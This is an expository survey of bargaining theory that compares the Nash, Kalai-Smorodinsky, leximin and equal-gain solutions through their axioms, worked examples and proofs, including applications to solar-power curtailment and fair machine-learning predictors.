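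The regulation also reverses the rule's choice between two agreements that are feasible both before and after it. The rule chose (16.2, 37.7) over (20.8, 27.7) before the regulation and chooses (20.8, 27.7) afterward. No single ranking of agreements by the players' gains can produce both choices. Peitler describes a literature in which a bargaining rule counts as rational only if it always picks the best agreement in one such ranking, whatever the feasible set. He does not accept this standard and requires only that the choice within each feasible set fit some von Neumann-Morgenstern preference, which may differ from set to set.

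*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies bargains between agents who have no causal contact, offers another reason to accept independence of irrelevant alternatives, one that applies to groups of three or more. It draws on a condition that Lensberg proposed in 1988. If a group has reached an agreement, and some members' gains are fixed while the others bargain again over what remains, the others should arrive at the gains they already had. Given Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment of the players, this condition is interchangeable with independence, so anyone who finds the condition compelling has a reason to prefer Nash's rule.

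### Why the removed agreements might matter

Luce and Raiffa attacked the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives in their 1957 book, well before 1975, and Peters and Wakker later found no powerful argument in its favour, according to *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017). Kapeller and Steinerberger also quote William Thomson's view that economists probably adopted Nash's solution because it is easy to calculate, and not for its axioms. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because the usual name assumes that the removed agreements are irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

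The regulation has cut the most George can gain by almost half, but independence requires him and Alice to keep the same agreement. Someone might therefore think the alternatives it removed are relevant. If the old Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement stayed in force, George would get 94% of the most he could now gain, while Alice would still get 54% of the most she could gain. Under Nash's rule, he would get 87.5% and she would get 58%.

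Whether this is a good objection depends on what the ideal point stands for. If it records claims, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule behaves as we would expect. Suppose a judge divides $100 between two creditors in proportion to what each is owed. If each is owed $100, each gets $50. If a court then finds that one debt was only $60, few people would call the judge inconsistent for reducing that creditor's share to $37.50, even though $50 is still less than the debt.

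Peitler defends the same conclusion without appealing to claims, by using each player's largest possible gain as the unit of measurement. Removing a player's best agreement forces us to rescale, which changes how the group evaluates all the other agreements. But the regulation changed only the unit, not how much George values the $117.70 he was going to get or how much Alice values her $46.20. Someone who already doubts that this is the right unit will see the $10 loss as a reason to choose a different one.

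Now suppose we start with the limit on George and lift it. His possibilities improve while Alice's largest possible gain stays at 30, so individual monotonicity applies. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then gives George $10 more. Nash's rule gives him the same amount as before, which individual monotonicity permits because it forbids only losses. Nash's rule therefore satisfies both axioms in this example, so if the example counts against either rule, it counts only against the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

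The two axioms conflict in the 1975 example. Any rule that satisfies independence and the three shared axioms is Nash's rule, so it must take 0.05 from player 2. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a rule "standard" if it is symmetric, scale invariant and at least weakly Pareto optimal. No standard rule satisfies both independence and individual monotonicity. The equal-gain rule satisfies both, but it is not standard because it depends on the units of utility. Anyone who wants to keep scale invariance has to decide whether it is worse for George to lose $10 when he loses prospects he would not have used, or for player 2 to lose 0.05 when every one of player 2's prospects is at least as good as before.

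### Weak independence

Both rules satisfy weak independence, which requires the chosen agreement to stay chosen when we remove others, provided that the disagreement point and the ideal point do not change. Nash's rule does so because it satisfies the full independence axiom. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does so because the line through those two points stays the same, and the chosen agreement is still the highest feasible point on it after we remove others.

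We could remove option B from Alice and George's problem and keep only A, C, the agreement at (16.2, 37.7) and mixtures of these. The ideal point would still be (30, 70), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would not change. The axiom does not apply to the regulation that limits George to 40, because that regulation lowers his largest possible gain.

Theorists have used this requirement under several names. Rachmilevitch calls it restricted independence of irrelevant alternatives and traces it to a 1977 paper by Roth, while Peitler lists versions that go back to Yu in 1973. The dual-self representation also uses a variant of it. Peitler describes weak independence as an axiom shared by Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and he shows that the relative utilitarian solution satisfies it too. A theorem that uses this axiom therefore needs something else to single out one of the three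 rules.

Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, supply an axiom about additions. Expansion independence requires that when the feasible set grows and the chosen agreement is still Pareto optimal, it stays chosen. Their reason is that any move away from it would now hurt at least one player. The weak version applies only when the ideal point does not change. Their results for the three rules are as follows:

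| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion independence | No | No | Yes |
| Weak expansion independence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |

With two players, Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and weak expansion independence are enough to single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Weak expansion independence can replace individual monotonicity in the fourth step of the proof above because the ideal point stays at (1, 1) as the proof moves from the symmetric set to the full one, and (7/13, 7/13) is Pareto optimal in both sets. Xu and Yoshihara note that theorists had widely believed the rule to have no rational-choice property, but it satisfies the weak form of both requirements, so it looks less like an exception to ordinary principles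 of choice.

Deng would reject weak expansion independence. In his example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still selects (0.75, 0.75) after the agreement (1, 0.6) becomes available, because (0.75, 0.75) is still Pareto optimal. Deng finds it hard to imagine that players would take no interest in a new opportunity, and he proposes that someone should always benefit from one. His own rule picks the point at which the part of the feasible set that is better for player 1 has the same area as the part that is better for player 2. Here that point is about (0.81, 0.71), so player 1 benefits but player 2 loses 0.04. Any change from (0.75, 0.75) had to make one of them worse off, since that agreement was still Pareto optimal.

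### Monotonicity in the disagreement point

Rachmilevitch has characterized the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in several ways without individual monotonicity, including one based on minimum gains for each player. His 2010 paper applies monotonicity to the disagreement point instead. Disagreement point monotonicity requires that a player end up strictly better off if their disagreement payoff rises while the other player's disagreement payoff and the feasible set stay the same. The axiom exempts problems whose ideal point is feasible, because both players can already get their best outcome.

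Rachmilevitch proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and weak independence. Nash's solution satisfies the other four axioms and a milder version of this one, under which a better fallback must not hurt. It fails the full axiom because that requires a strict improvement.

Suppose that Alice would get $35 instead of $30 if her talks with George failed. Nash's rule then selects option B, which pays her $50. It keeps selecting B as her fallback rises to $40, because the exchange rate between the players jumps from 2 to 3 at B. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the same increase in her fallback raises her payment from about $48.60 to about $50.90.

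To see how the proof works, suppose a rule satisfies the other axioms but gives Alice and George (17.5, 35), Nash's agreement, instead of equal shares.

1. Remove every agreement except A, C, (17.5, 35), disagreement, and mixtures of these. The ideal point is still (30, 70), so by weak independence the rule still chooses (17.5, 35).
2. Alice has more than an equal share there. Raise her fallback until the two shares match. This happens when her fallback has improved by about $2.71. Measured from the new disagreement point, (17.5, 35) then gives each player about 54% of the largest possible gain.
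3. If we leave out agreements below Alice's new fallback and count gains in shares, the remaining set is symmetric. The rule must therefore choose the point of equal shares, which is (17.5, 35) again.
4. Alice's fallback has improved and her result has not, so the rule violates disagreement point monotonicity.

The same construction works against any other agreement with unequal shares. If the rule favours George, we raise his fallback instead.

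This gives a defender of equal shares an argument that does not depend on what should happen when the feasible set grows, but it relies on the word "strictly". Most people would accept that a stronger fallback should not hurt a player, and Nash's rule already guarantees that. It is less clear that every extra dollar of fallback must change the agreement. Option B is a corner of the feasible set, where George suddenly has to give up more for each further gain to Alice, and two bargainers might reasonably stay there while Alice's fallback rises by a few dollars.

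### Doing without Pareto optimality

All of these characterizations assume some form of Pareto optimality. This suits an arbitrator, who has no reason to waste anything, but it is a stronger assumption about real bargainers, who sometimes end up in strikes and lawsuits. The forecasting reading would be better supported if efficiency followed from the other axioms.

Roth had shown that efficiency follows from Nash's other axioms if we assume instead that both players gain something. In 1979 he weakened this assumption to require only that neither player end up worse off than under disagreement. This allows only one additional rule, which always selects the disagreement point. Rachmilevitch obtained analogous results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014). Neither solution therefore has an advantage regarding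 efficiency, because in both cases the other axioms rule out agreements that waste part of the possible gains, unless the players gain nothing from bargaining.

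## Maximizing the smallest share

An arbitrator can apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule without drawing a line to the ideal point. She scores each feasible agreement by the smallest share any player gets from it, and picks the one with the highest score. In the earlier notation, she chooses the feasible x that maximizes minᵢ xᵢ/aᵢ. This is called a maxmin rule because it maximizes a minimum.

### Why both descriptions pick the same point

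Suppose there are two players and the feasible set is convex. Let (T, T) be the shares at the highest feasible point on the line to the ideal point. We have already proved that this point is Pareto optimal.

1. The smaller share at (T, T) is T, so the highest score is at least T.
2. Take any other feasible agreement z. If both shares at z were at least T, one of them would have to be above T, because z is a different point. Then z would be better for one player and worse for neither, which contradicts Pareto optimality.
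3. So one of the shares at z is below T, and z scores less than (T, T).

The proof uses convexity only to establish Pareto optimality. Without convexity, or with three or more players, several agreements can tie for the highest score.

We can check this for Alice and George by following the Pareto optimal agreements from option C to option A. Along the way, Alice's share rises from 0 to 1 and George's falls from 1 to 0. Alice's share is the smaller one until the two are equal, and George's is smaller after that. The smaller share is therefore largest where the two are equal, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

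| Agreement | Alice's share | George's share | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nash | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Levels, gains and shares

The best-known maxmin rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair distribution makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) summarizes his argument. People choose a policy behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. A person can rationally accept a policy that makes her the worst-off person only if she would have been even worse off under any other policy.

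Rawls's rule compares how well off people are rather than their shares. If dollars measure how well off Alice and George are, Alice is worse off than George under every option, since she gets at most $60 and he gets at least $80. A Rawlsian arbitrator would therefore choose option A, which gives Alice the most she can get and George only his fallback. The equal-gain rule, which maximizes the smallest gain here, pays Alice $52.50 and George $102.50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule pays Alice about $46.20 and George about $117.70.

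Who counts as worse off can depend on the rule. Option B pays Alice $50, a gain of 20, and George $110, a gain of 30. Alice has less money and a smaller gain, but she has 67% of her largest possible gain, while George has 43% of his. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore treats George as worse off and moves the agreement in his favour.

Rawls's argument does not support maximizing the smallest share. Someone behind the veil who compared $50 with $110 would worry about turning out to be Alice. To extend the argument to shares, we would have to assume that people care about the fraction they get of the most they could have had, rather than the amount they get.

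A better defence of shares is that we may be unable to compare levels or gains between people. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) consider a grid operator who must limit the output of household solar panels when the network cannot carry all of it. They do not assume that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. Without such comparisons, by a result they attribute to Amartya Sen and others, no continuous ranking can both place one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it and rank any two outcomes using only people's utilities at those two. Matt and colleagues relax the second condition by adding two reference points for each household, a fallback and a best case, and then rank outcomes by the smallest share.

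Nash's product of gains also avoids comparisons between people, and needs only the fallback. Matt and colleagues prefer shares because of individual monotonicity. A household that upgrades its panels should not end up with less, and they expect this to encourage investment. Chen and Hooker reject the starting point of both rules because, they say, we arguably cannot judge fairness at all without comparing people's utilities.

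### The weight a fraction can bear

A share measures how far a player has moved from one endpoint to another, so it has moral weight only if the endpoints do. Matt and colleagues show how much the choice of endpoints matters. Four of the rules that engineers had proposed for limiting solar output are equal-share rules with different endpoints, though they looked like rival ideas of fairness.

For example, suppose one household can generate 8 kilowatts and uses 2, and another can generate 7 and uses 4. The line out of their neighbourhood carries only 6 kilowatts, so together they can generate at most 12 of their possible 15. The four rules give these results:

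| What the rule equalizes | Fallback | Best case | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of possible generation | Nothing | Full generation | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Fraction of possible exports | Own use | Full generation | 6 | 6 |
| Amount exported | Own use | Own use plus a fixed allowance | 5 | 7 |
| Amount cut | Full generation minus a fixed cut | Full generation | 6.5 | 5.5 |

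The households have equal shares in every row, yet the second household's output ranges from 5.5 to 7 kilowatts. Setting the fallback at a household's own use assumes that people have a right to use the power they generate, while a fixed export allowance assumes that everyone has an equal right to the grid. Someone has to argue for these rights separately, because equal shares give no reason to prefer either. The last two rows also stretch the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since the operator chooses the allowance and the cut instead of deriving them from what is feasible.

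The outcome in Gauthier's theory of the social contract also depends on the parties' initial position. Lehning observes in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in that position is likely to carry over into the outcome. Raising George's fallback by $20 cost Alice about $4, and she would have lost just as much if he had stolen the $20 from a third person. Braybrooke asks whether the inequalities that Gauthier's principle produces are acceptable. If George can gain at most 70 and Alice at most 30, giving them equal shares of those maximums always makes George's gain 7/3 of Alice's.

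Comparing fractions can also be useful when nobody has a moral claim. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, use the rule to choose designs that must meet several objectives, such as the accuracy and running time of a neural network. It is hard to say how many seconds an improvement in accuracy is worth, and equal fractions give a compromise without setting an exchange rate between the two.

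Binois and colleagues warn that this compromise depends strongly on the disagreement point. It also changes if we replace an objective with its logarithm. Alice and George do not have this problem, because their choices between lotteries fix their utilities up to a zero and a unit, but an engineer could reasonably measure either running time or its logarithm. Binois and colleagues therefore suggest replacing each value with its rank among the possible designs, which stays the same under any increasing transformation. The compromise then depends on which designs we count as possible and how often we count each kind.

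### Large gains forgone

Shares have one clear advantage over levels. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) points out that a maxmin rule over levels can impose a large loss on others to help someone who could not have gained much anyway. Suppose option B disappears and option A pays Alice only $31. She can now gain at most $1, while George can still gain $70. A Rawlsian arbitrator would still choose option A, which costs George $70 to give Alice $1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses an even mix of A and C, so Alice gains 50 cents and George gains $35.

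George still gives up $35 so that Alice can have 50 cents. Chen and Hooker object to the rule because equal shares keep everyone's gains small when the others must give up a lot for one player to gain. In their extreme case, one player can gain only if the others gain nothing. The line to the ideal point then leaves the feasible set immediately, and everyone stays at the disagreement point.

This extreme case cannot occur in a convex set. With n players, for each player i there is an agreement that gives i the largest possible gain, aᵢ, and leaves nobody below the disagreement point. Because the set is convex, a lottery that picks each of these n agreements with probability 1/n is feasible. Player i gets aᵢ with probability 1/n and at least zero otherwise, so every player's share is at least 1/n. The maxmin rule maximizes the smallest share, so it also guarantees everyone at least 1/n.

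If the set is also comprehensive, the players can throw away any part of their shares above 1/n. This makes the point where all shares equal 1/n feasible, so the highest feasible point on the line to the ideal point also gives each player a share of at least 1/n. For Alice and George in the original example, the lottery is an even mix of A and C, which gives them gains of 15 and 35, half of their largest possible gains.

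No rule can guarantee every player a share above 1/n in every problem. In some problems, each player's best agreement leaves the others with nothing, and the only alternatives are mixtures of these agreements. The shares then add up to at most 1, so at least one player gets 1/n or less.

Chen and Hooker still have reason to worry about the extreme case, because they write for planners whose models include yes-or-no decisions, such as where to open emergency shelters. Without lotteries or turn-taking, the feasible set may not be convex. Chen and Hooker note that the other schemes they consider, including Nash's, still allow a gain in the extreme case. But with two players, Nash's product is zero at every agreement in that case, so his rule permits a gain without requiring one.

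The 1/n guarantee also limits how much total gain the players can forgo. Everyone gets at least 1/n of their largest possible gain, so the total is at least 1/n of the sum of those largest gains, which no agreement can exceed. Two players therefore get at least half of the largest possible total, but a hundred players might get only 1%. Suppose one of a hundred people could gain $10,000 and the others $1 each, but only one person can gain, and they can draw lots to decide who. Equal shares give everyone a 1% chance, so their expected total is about $101. Choosing the first person for certain would give a total of $10,000.

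Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, calculate the largest possible losses of this kind. They find that the losses are largest when one player can gain a lot and everyone else very little. The worst-case loss under Nash's rule also approaches 100% as the number of players grows, and in the example of the hundred people Nash's rule selects the same lottery. In the original example with Alice and George, the Kalai-Smorodinsky total of 53.8 is slightly higher than Nash's 52.5, but both are well below the 70 available at option C.

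Whether these losses are real depends on whether the players' gains have a common unit. Cao and colleagues argue that we can set everyone's largest gain equal when utilities only represent preferences, but not when they measure something meaningful in itself, such as healthy years of life for transplant patients, delays for airlines, or money for firms. If there is a common unit, giving up $35 so that someone else can have 50 cents is a waste. If not, 50 cents might matter more to Alice than $35 does to George, and the objection gives no basis for calling her gain small.

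If we add up shares instead of dollars, the rule's total for two players is at most a ninth below the largest possible total. Suppose the rule gives the equal shares (T, T). By convexity, every agreement that gives Alice more than T lies on or below the line from (0, 1) through (T, T). That line reaches (1, 2 − 1/T), so the shares in such an agreement add up to at most 3 − 1/T. The same bound holds when the other player gets more than T. The ratio of the rule's total, 2T, to 3 − 1/T is smallest at T = 2/3, where it is 8/9.

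### One predictor for several groups

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the rule to machine learning. A lender or an employer may use one predictor for several population groups, even though improving it for one group can make it worse for another. Han and colleagues treat the groups as players who bargain over which predictor to use:

| Bargaining | Prediction |
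|---|---|
| Player | Population group |
| Utility | The group's average error, with a minus sign |
| Disagreement point | Each group's error under a baseline predictor |
| Ideal point | Each group's error under the predictor that is best for that group |
| Share | Relative improvement: the reduction in error from the baseline, divided by the largest possible reduction |

The groups choose the predictor that maximizes the smallest relative improvement. They do not need lotteries if the error measure is convex and any average of two available predictors is also available. Averaging the predictions then does at least as well for every group as tossing a coin between the predictors.

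Several existing methods also correspond to bargaining rules. Minimizing the largest group error is Rawls's rule, and maximizing the smallest reduction in error is the equal-gain rule. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from a group's best result, is the equal-loss rule.

In one example, Han and colleagues predict the logarithm of income for full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone, using data from the 2018 American Community Survey. The largest possible reduction in error is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. The relative improvements are:

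| Method | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Maxmin relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

If we call the largest possible reduction 1 unit for white workers and 10 units for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their best result and non-white workers about 1.8 units short. These shortfalls are equal up to rounding, as the method is designed to make them. But white workers could gain only 1 unit, so their predictions end up worse than if the predictor had ignored age.

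Moving to equal shares improves the average result by about 1.3 units for white workers and worsens it by about 2.5 units for non-white workers. The average over all workers improves because most workers in North Dakota are white. Someone who gives the two groups equal weight could still call the change a waste, as Chen and Hooker might.

Large differences between groups are common in these data. Han and colleagues tested 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature. One group's largest possible reduction was more than twice the other's in 26% of them, and the two reductions were roughly equal in only 27%. Using all four features together narrowed the gap in North Dakota from a factor of ten to about three.

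Maximizing the smallest relative improvement guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the available predictors. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the predictor with the highest minimum improvement gives every group at least zero. Minimax regret lacks this guarantee, although a designer could add it as a separate requirement.

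They also prove that a predictor trained on a sample approaches the best possible minimum as the sample grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The bound is weaker when some group has little room for improvement, because a small mistake in estimating that group's error then changes its fraction a lot.

Han and colleagues also conclude from individual monotonicity that a richer set of predictors leaves no group worse off. This holds for two groups if neither group's best result changes. Otherwise a group can lose, as Alice lost 67 cents when option C improved for George.

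The 1/n guarantee does not hold for Han and colleagues' method, because they take each group's best predictor even if it leaves other groups below the baseline. In North Dakota, the best predictor for non-white workers must be even worse for white workers than the minimax regret predictor. Including such a predictor is like counting option D, which George would have refused.

Suppose a predictor puts weights on two uncorrelated features with equal variance. The best weights are (1, 0) for one group and (−0.5, 0.87) for the other, and the baseline puts no weight on either feature. The maxmin rule chooses the weights halfway between these two, and each group gets a relative improvement of only 25%. If we instead count only predictors that leave the other group no worse off than the baseline, each group's largest possible improvement shrinks to 46% of its former size. The same predictor therefore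 gives each group a share of 54%, which satisfies the guarantee of one half.

The result also depends on how we measure error. Suppose a group's squared error falls from 1 to 0.49 and could have fallen to 0.25, so the group has achieved 68% of its possible improvement. If we use the square root of that error instead, it falls from 1 to 0.7 and could have fallen to 0.5, so the group has achieved only 60%.

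Han and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline also matters, and recommend a simple one fixed in advance, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. Even with this baseline, a group whose average income is far from the overall average starts with a larger error, so part of its possible improvement comes from correcting its average and not from using age.

They also allow an existing model that uses fewer features as the baseline, but advise against one that is already a compromise between the groups. Suppose an existing model captures half of one group's possible improvement and none of the other's. If both groups then get 50% of what remains, the first ends up with 75% of its total possible improvement and the second with 50%.

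## Three or more players, and sets that are not convex

For two players and a convex feasible set, the highest feasible point on the line to the ideal point is also the agreement that maximizes the smallest share. With three or more players, or a feasible set that is not convex, the two definitions can give different agreements.

### A third player

Suppose option B disappears, and Alice and George now need a third person, Clara, to sign any agreement. Clara gains $10 from either option A or option C. In the order Alice, George, Clara, the shares are (1, 0, 1) under option A, (0, 1, 1) under option C and (0, 0, 0) under disagreement. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1).

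If the three reach an agreement with probability p, Clara's share is p, while Alice's and George's shares add up to p. All three shares can be equal only if p is zero. The line to the ideal point therefore meets the feasible set only at the disagreement point, so the line rule gives everyone nothing. The maxmin rule selects (1/2, 1/2, 1), an even lottery between A and C.

The line rule does better if Clara can throw money away. The point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is then feasible, because Alice and George can toss a coin between A and C while Clara discards $5. But (1/2, 1/2, 1) is better for Clara and no worse for the others, so the solution is still not Pareto optimal. Bringing back option B doesn't help, because Alice and George would each get 7/13, as before, and Clara would still have to discard about $4.62 of her $10.

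Now that Clara can discard money, the maxmin rule no longer selects a single agreement. Every agreement that gives Alice and George 1/2 each and Clara anything from 1/2 to 1 has the same smallest share, 1/2. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the remaining shares, and selects (1/2, 1/2, 1).

The line rule can even leave all three players worse off than they need to be. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example in which each player has a favourite agreement that leaves the others with nothing, and there are two compromises, with shares of (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Leximin selects the first compromise and the line rule selects the second. If we remove the second compromise and players cannot throw gains away, the line rule gives each player only 7/12, or about 0.583, although all three would get more from the first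 compromise.

### Roth's impossibility result

Roth proved in 1979 that, for three or more players, no rule defined on all convex bargaining problems satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity, the axiom that no player loses when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays where it is. So no rule can extend Kalai and Smorodinsky's two-player solution to three players and keep their axioms. The theorem does not assume scale invariance, so the impossibility would remain even if the players' utilities could be measured in a common unit.

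His proof for three players uses Clara's problem:

1. Every Pareto optimal agreement is option A, option C or a lottery between them, so the rule must give Clara a share of 1.
2. Enlarge the feasible set to include all combinations of shares between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1).
3. The larger set is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality each player gets 2/3.
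4. Clara's share has fallen from 1 to 2/3, which violates restricted monotonicity.

The same proof works if players can throw gains away. The contradiction does not arise with two players, because Clara is certain of a full share only when two other people compete with each other.

Each rule must therefore give up one of the axioms. If players can throw gains away, three familiar rules give these results:

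| Rule | Clara's problem | Larger set | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the ideal point | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | Pareto optimality |
| Leximin | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | Restricted monotonicity |
| Nash | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | Restricted monotonicity |

Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, showed that Pareto optimality and restricted monotonicity conflict for three or more players even without symmetry. We can see why from Roth's example. The shares in the larger set add up to at most 2, so somebody gets less than 1. We can then choose a smaller set in which that person takes Clara's role and must get 1.

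We could instead keep the axioms and exclude problems like Clara's. With free disposal, no agreement is better for all players than the highest point on the line. Suppose that any player with something to spare could give a little of it to each of the others. The players could then turn any agreement that was better for one of them and worse for none into one that was better for everybody, so the point on the line would have to be Pareto optimal. But Clara cannot pass her $10 to Alice or George, and many real bargains include a player who can't transfer a gain to the others.

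### Leximin and the monotonicity it keeps

Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, describes leximin as a procedure for convex sets with free disposal. The procedure starts at the disagreement point and raises all shares at the same rate until at least one player's share can rise no further. It then fixes the shares of the players who are stuck and continues to raise the others. At least one player gets stuck in each round, so there are at most as many rounds as players.

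In Clara's problem, the first round ends at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the point the line rule selects. Alice's and George's shares stay at 1/2, but the second round raises Clara's to 1. With only two players, the first round ends at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is Pareto optimal, so a second round can't raise either player's share without lowering the other's.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that leximin is the only solution for any number of players that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, weak independence and a version of individual monotonicity. Under this version, if one feasible set contains another and both allow the same combinations of gains for everyone except one player, that player must get at least as much in the larger set. Driesen interprets the axiom to mean that no bargainer can gain by destroying his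 own utility.

The axiom doesn't protect Clara in Roth's example, because the combinations available to Alice and George differ between the two sets. Their shares add up to at most 1 in the original problem, but in the larger set both can have a share of 1 if Clara gets nothing. Clara's largest possible gain is $10 in both sets, so her prospects are no better in the larger one, while the other two can now both do well at her expense. It seems reasonable that she should lose something. This makes restricted monotonicity much less attractive for three players than for two, so it matters little that leximin violates it.

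### When one player leaves

Lensberg's condition, that the others should keep their agreement when one player leaves with the agreed gain, creates a different problem for leximin.

Suppose that Alice's and George's shares can add up to at most 1, that all three shares can add up to at most 1.5, and that no share can exceed 1. Leximin gives each player 1/2. If Alice leaves with her half, George and Clara have a total of 1 to divide. George can now get at most 1/2, and Clara can still get up to 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule applied to these new maximums gives George 1/3 and Clara 2/3, instead of the 1/2 each in the original agreement.

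Driesen proposes a weaker requirement called conditional consistency. The remaining two players must keep their agreement only if the third player's departure has reduced their largest possible gains in the same proportion. In our example, George's largest possible gain has halved and Clara's has not changed, so the requirement does not apply. If players' demands depend on the most they could get, George bargains from a weaker position after Alice leaves, so the outcome is little guide to what Clara should have conceded to him before Alice left.

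This reply assumes that the players' largest possible gains matter in bargaining. Driesen acknowledges this and says he is not criticizing the stronger condition as such. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will still see George's loss as an objection to leximin.

Driesen also replaces symmetry with conditional consistency. If a rule satisfies this axiom and Imai's other axioms, and always leaves everyone better off than under disagreement, it must follow the leximin procedure, except that different players' shares may rise at different fixed rates. Leximin is the case in which all the rates are equal. The line rule satisfies every axiom in this theorem except Pareto optimality, so a defender of the line rule must justify accepting outcomes that are not Pareto optimal.

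### Bargaining without lotteries

The feasible sets so far have been convex because the players could use lotteries. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, argue that lotteries should not always be allowed, because people end up with the outcome of a lottery rather than the lottery itself. For example, two free people might toss a fair coin to decide which becomes the other's slave. Both may prefer this gamble to staying as they are, and it gives them equal expected gains, but the resulting society is not egalitarian.

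Conley and Wilkie add that the loser will refuse to comply unless there is a binding contract, since slavery is worse than disagreement. This problem is less serious for Alice and George, because none of their options leaves either of them worse off than disagreement. But an arbitrator might still care how equal their results are after the draw.

Suppose that Alice and George must choose between gains of (30, 35) and (15, 70). They can throw gains away, but they cannot use lotteries or take turns. Their shares are (1, 1/2) under the first option and (1/2, 1) under the second. Plotted in shares, the feasible set is a square with its upper right quarter removed, so the two shares cannot both exceed 1/2.

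We can replace 1/2 with any number x between 0 and 1. The feasible set is then the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] without the corner above (x, x). The rules give these results:

| Rule | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, x) and (x, 1) | ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2) |
| Line to the ideal point | (x, x) | ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2) |
| Largest smallest share | Every point whose smaller share is x | ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2) |
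| Leximin | (1, x) and (x, 1) | ((1 + x)/2, (1 + x)/2) |
| Largest sum of shares | (1, x) and (x, 1) | (1, x), (x, 1) and all their mixtures |

Without lotteries, the line rule gives Alice and George gains of (15, 35). Each gets the worse of their two possible results, and one has to throw money away. The two-player proof of Pareto optimality fails because the segment joining (1, x) to (x, 1) now lies outside the feasible set.

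Nash's product has two maximizers here, so his rule no longer gives a single answer. To restore one, Conley and Wilkie propose finding Nash's solution as if lotteries were available, drawing a line to it from the disagreement point, and taking the highest feasible point on that line. The possible lotteries influence the agreement, but the players never have to hold one. In this example the result is again (x, x).

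### Two kinds of symmetry

Conley and Wilkie (1991), in *The bargaining problem without convexity*, showed that Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem still holds for comprehensive sets, even if they are not convex, when weak Pareto optimality replaces Pareto optimality. The weaker axiom rules out an agreement only if another would make every player better off, so it permits (x, x) even if one player could gain without the other losing.

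Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, replaced monotonicity with weak independence. They proved that the line rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with weak Pareto optimality, strong symmetry and scale invariance. Their theorem also covers any number of players.

In a symmetric problem, strong symmetry requires equal gains, while ordinary symmetry requires only that if the rule selects an agreement, it also selects the agreement with the players' gains swapped. The two axioms coincide for convex sets if the rule must select a single point. Without convexity, Nash's rule can select both (1, x) and (x, 1), which satisfies ordinary symmetry but violates strong symmetry.

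The square with its corner removed is central to the proofs of both theorems. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) sketch these proofs for two players in a survey also called *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*. Take any comprehensive set, measured in shares, whose highest point with equal shares is (t, t).

1. The set fits inside the square with the corner above (t, t) removed, because no feasible agreement gives both players more than t.
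2. By strong symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the rule must select (t, t) from this larger set.
3. The two sets have the same ideal point. By weak independence, the rule must select (t, t) from the original set too.

For Conley and Wilkie's theorem, we also need a smaller symmetric set inside the original one, with corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and (t, t) as its highest point with equal coordinates. The rule must select (t, t) from both the smaller and the larger set. By restricted monotonicity, its choice from the original set must lie between those two choices, so it is also (t, t).

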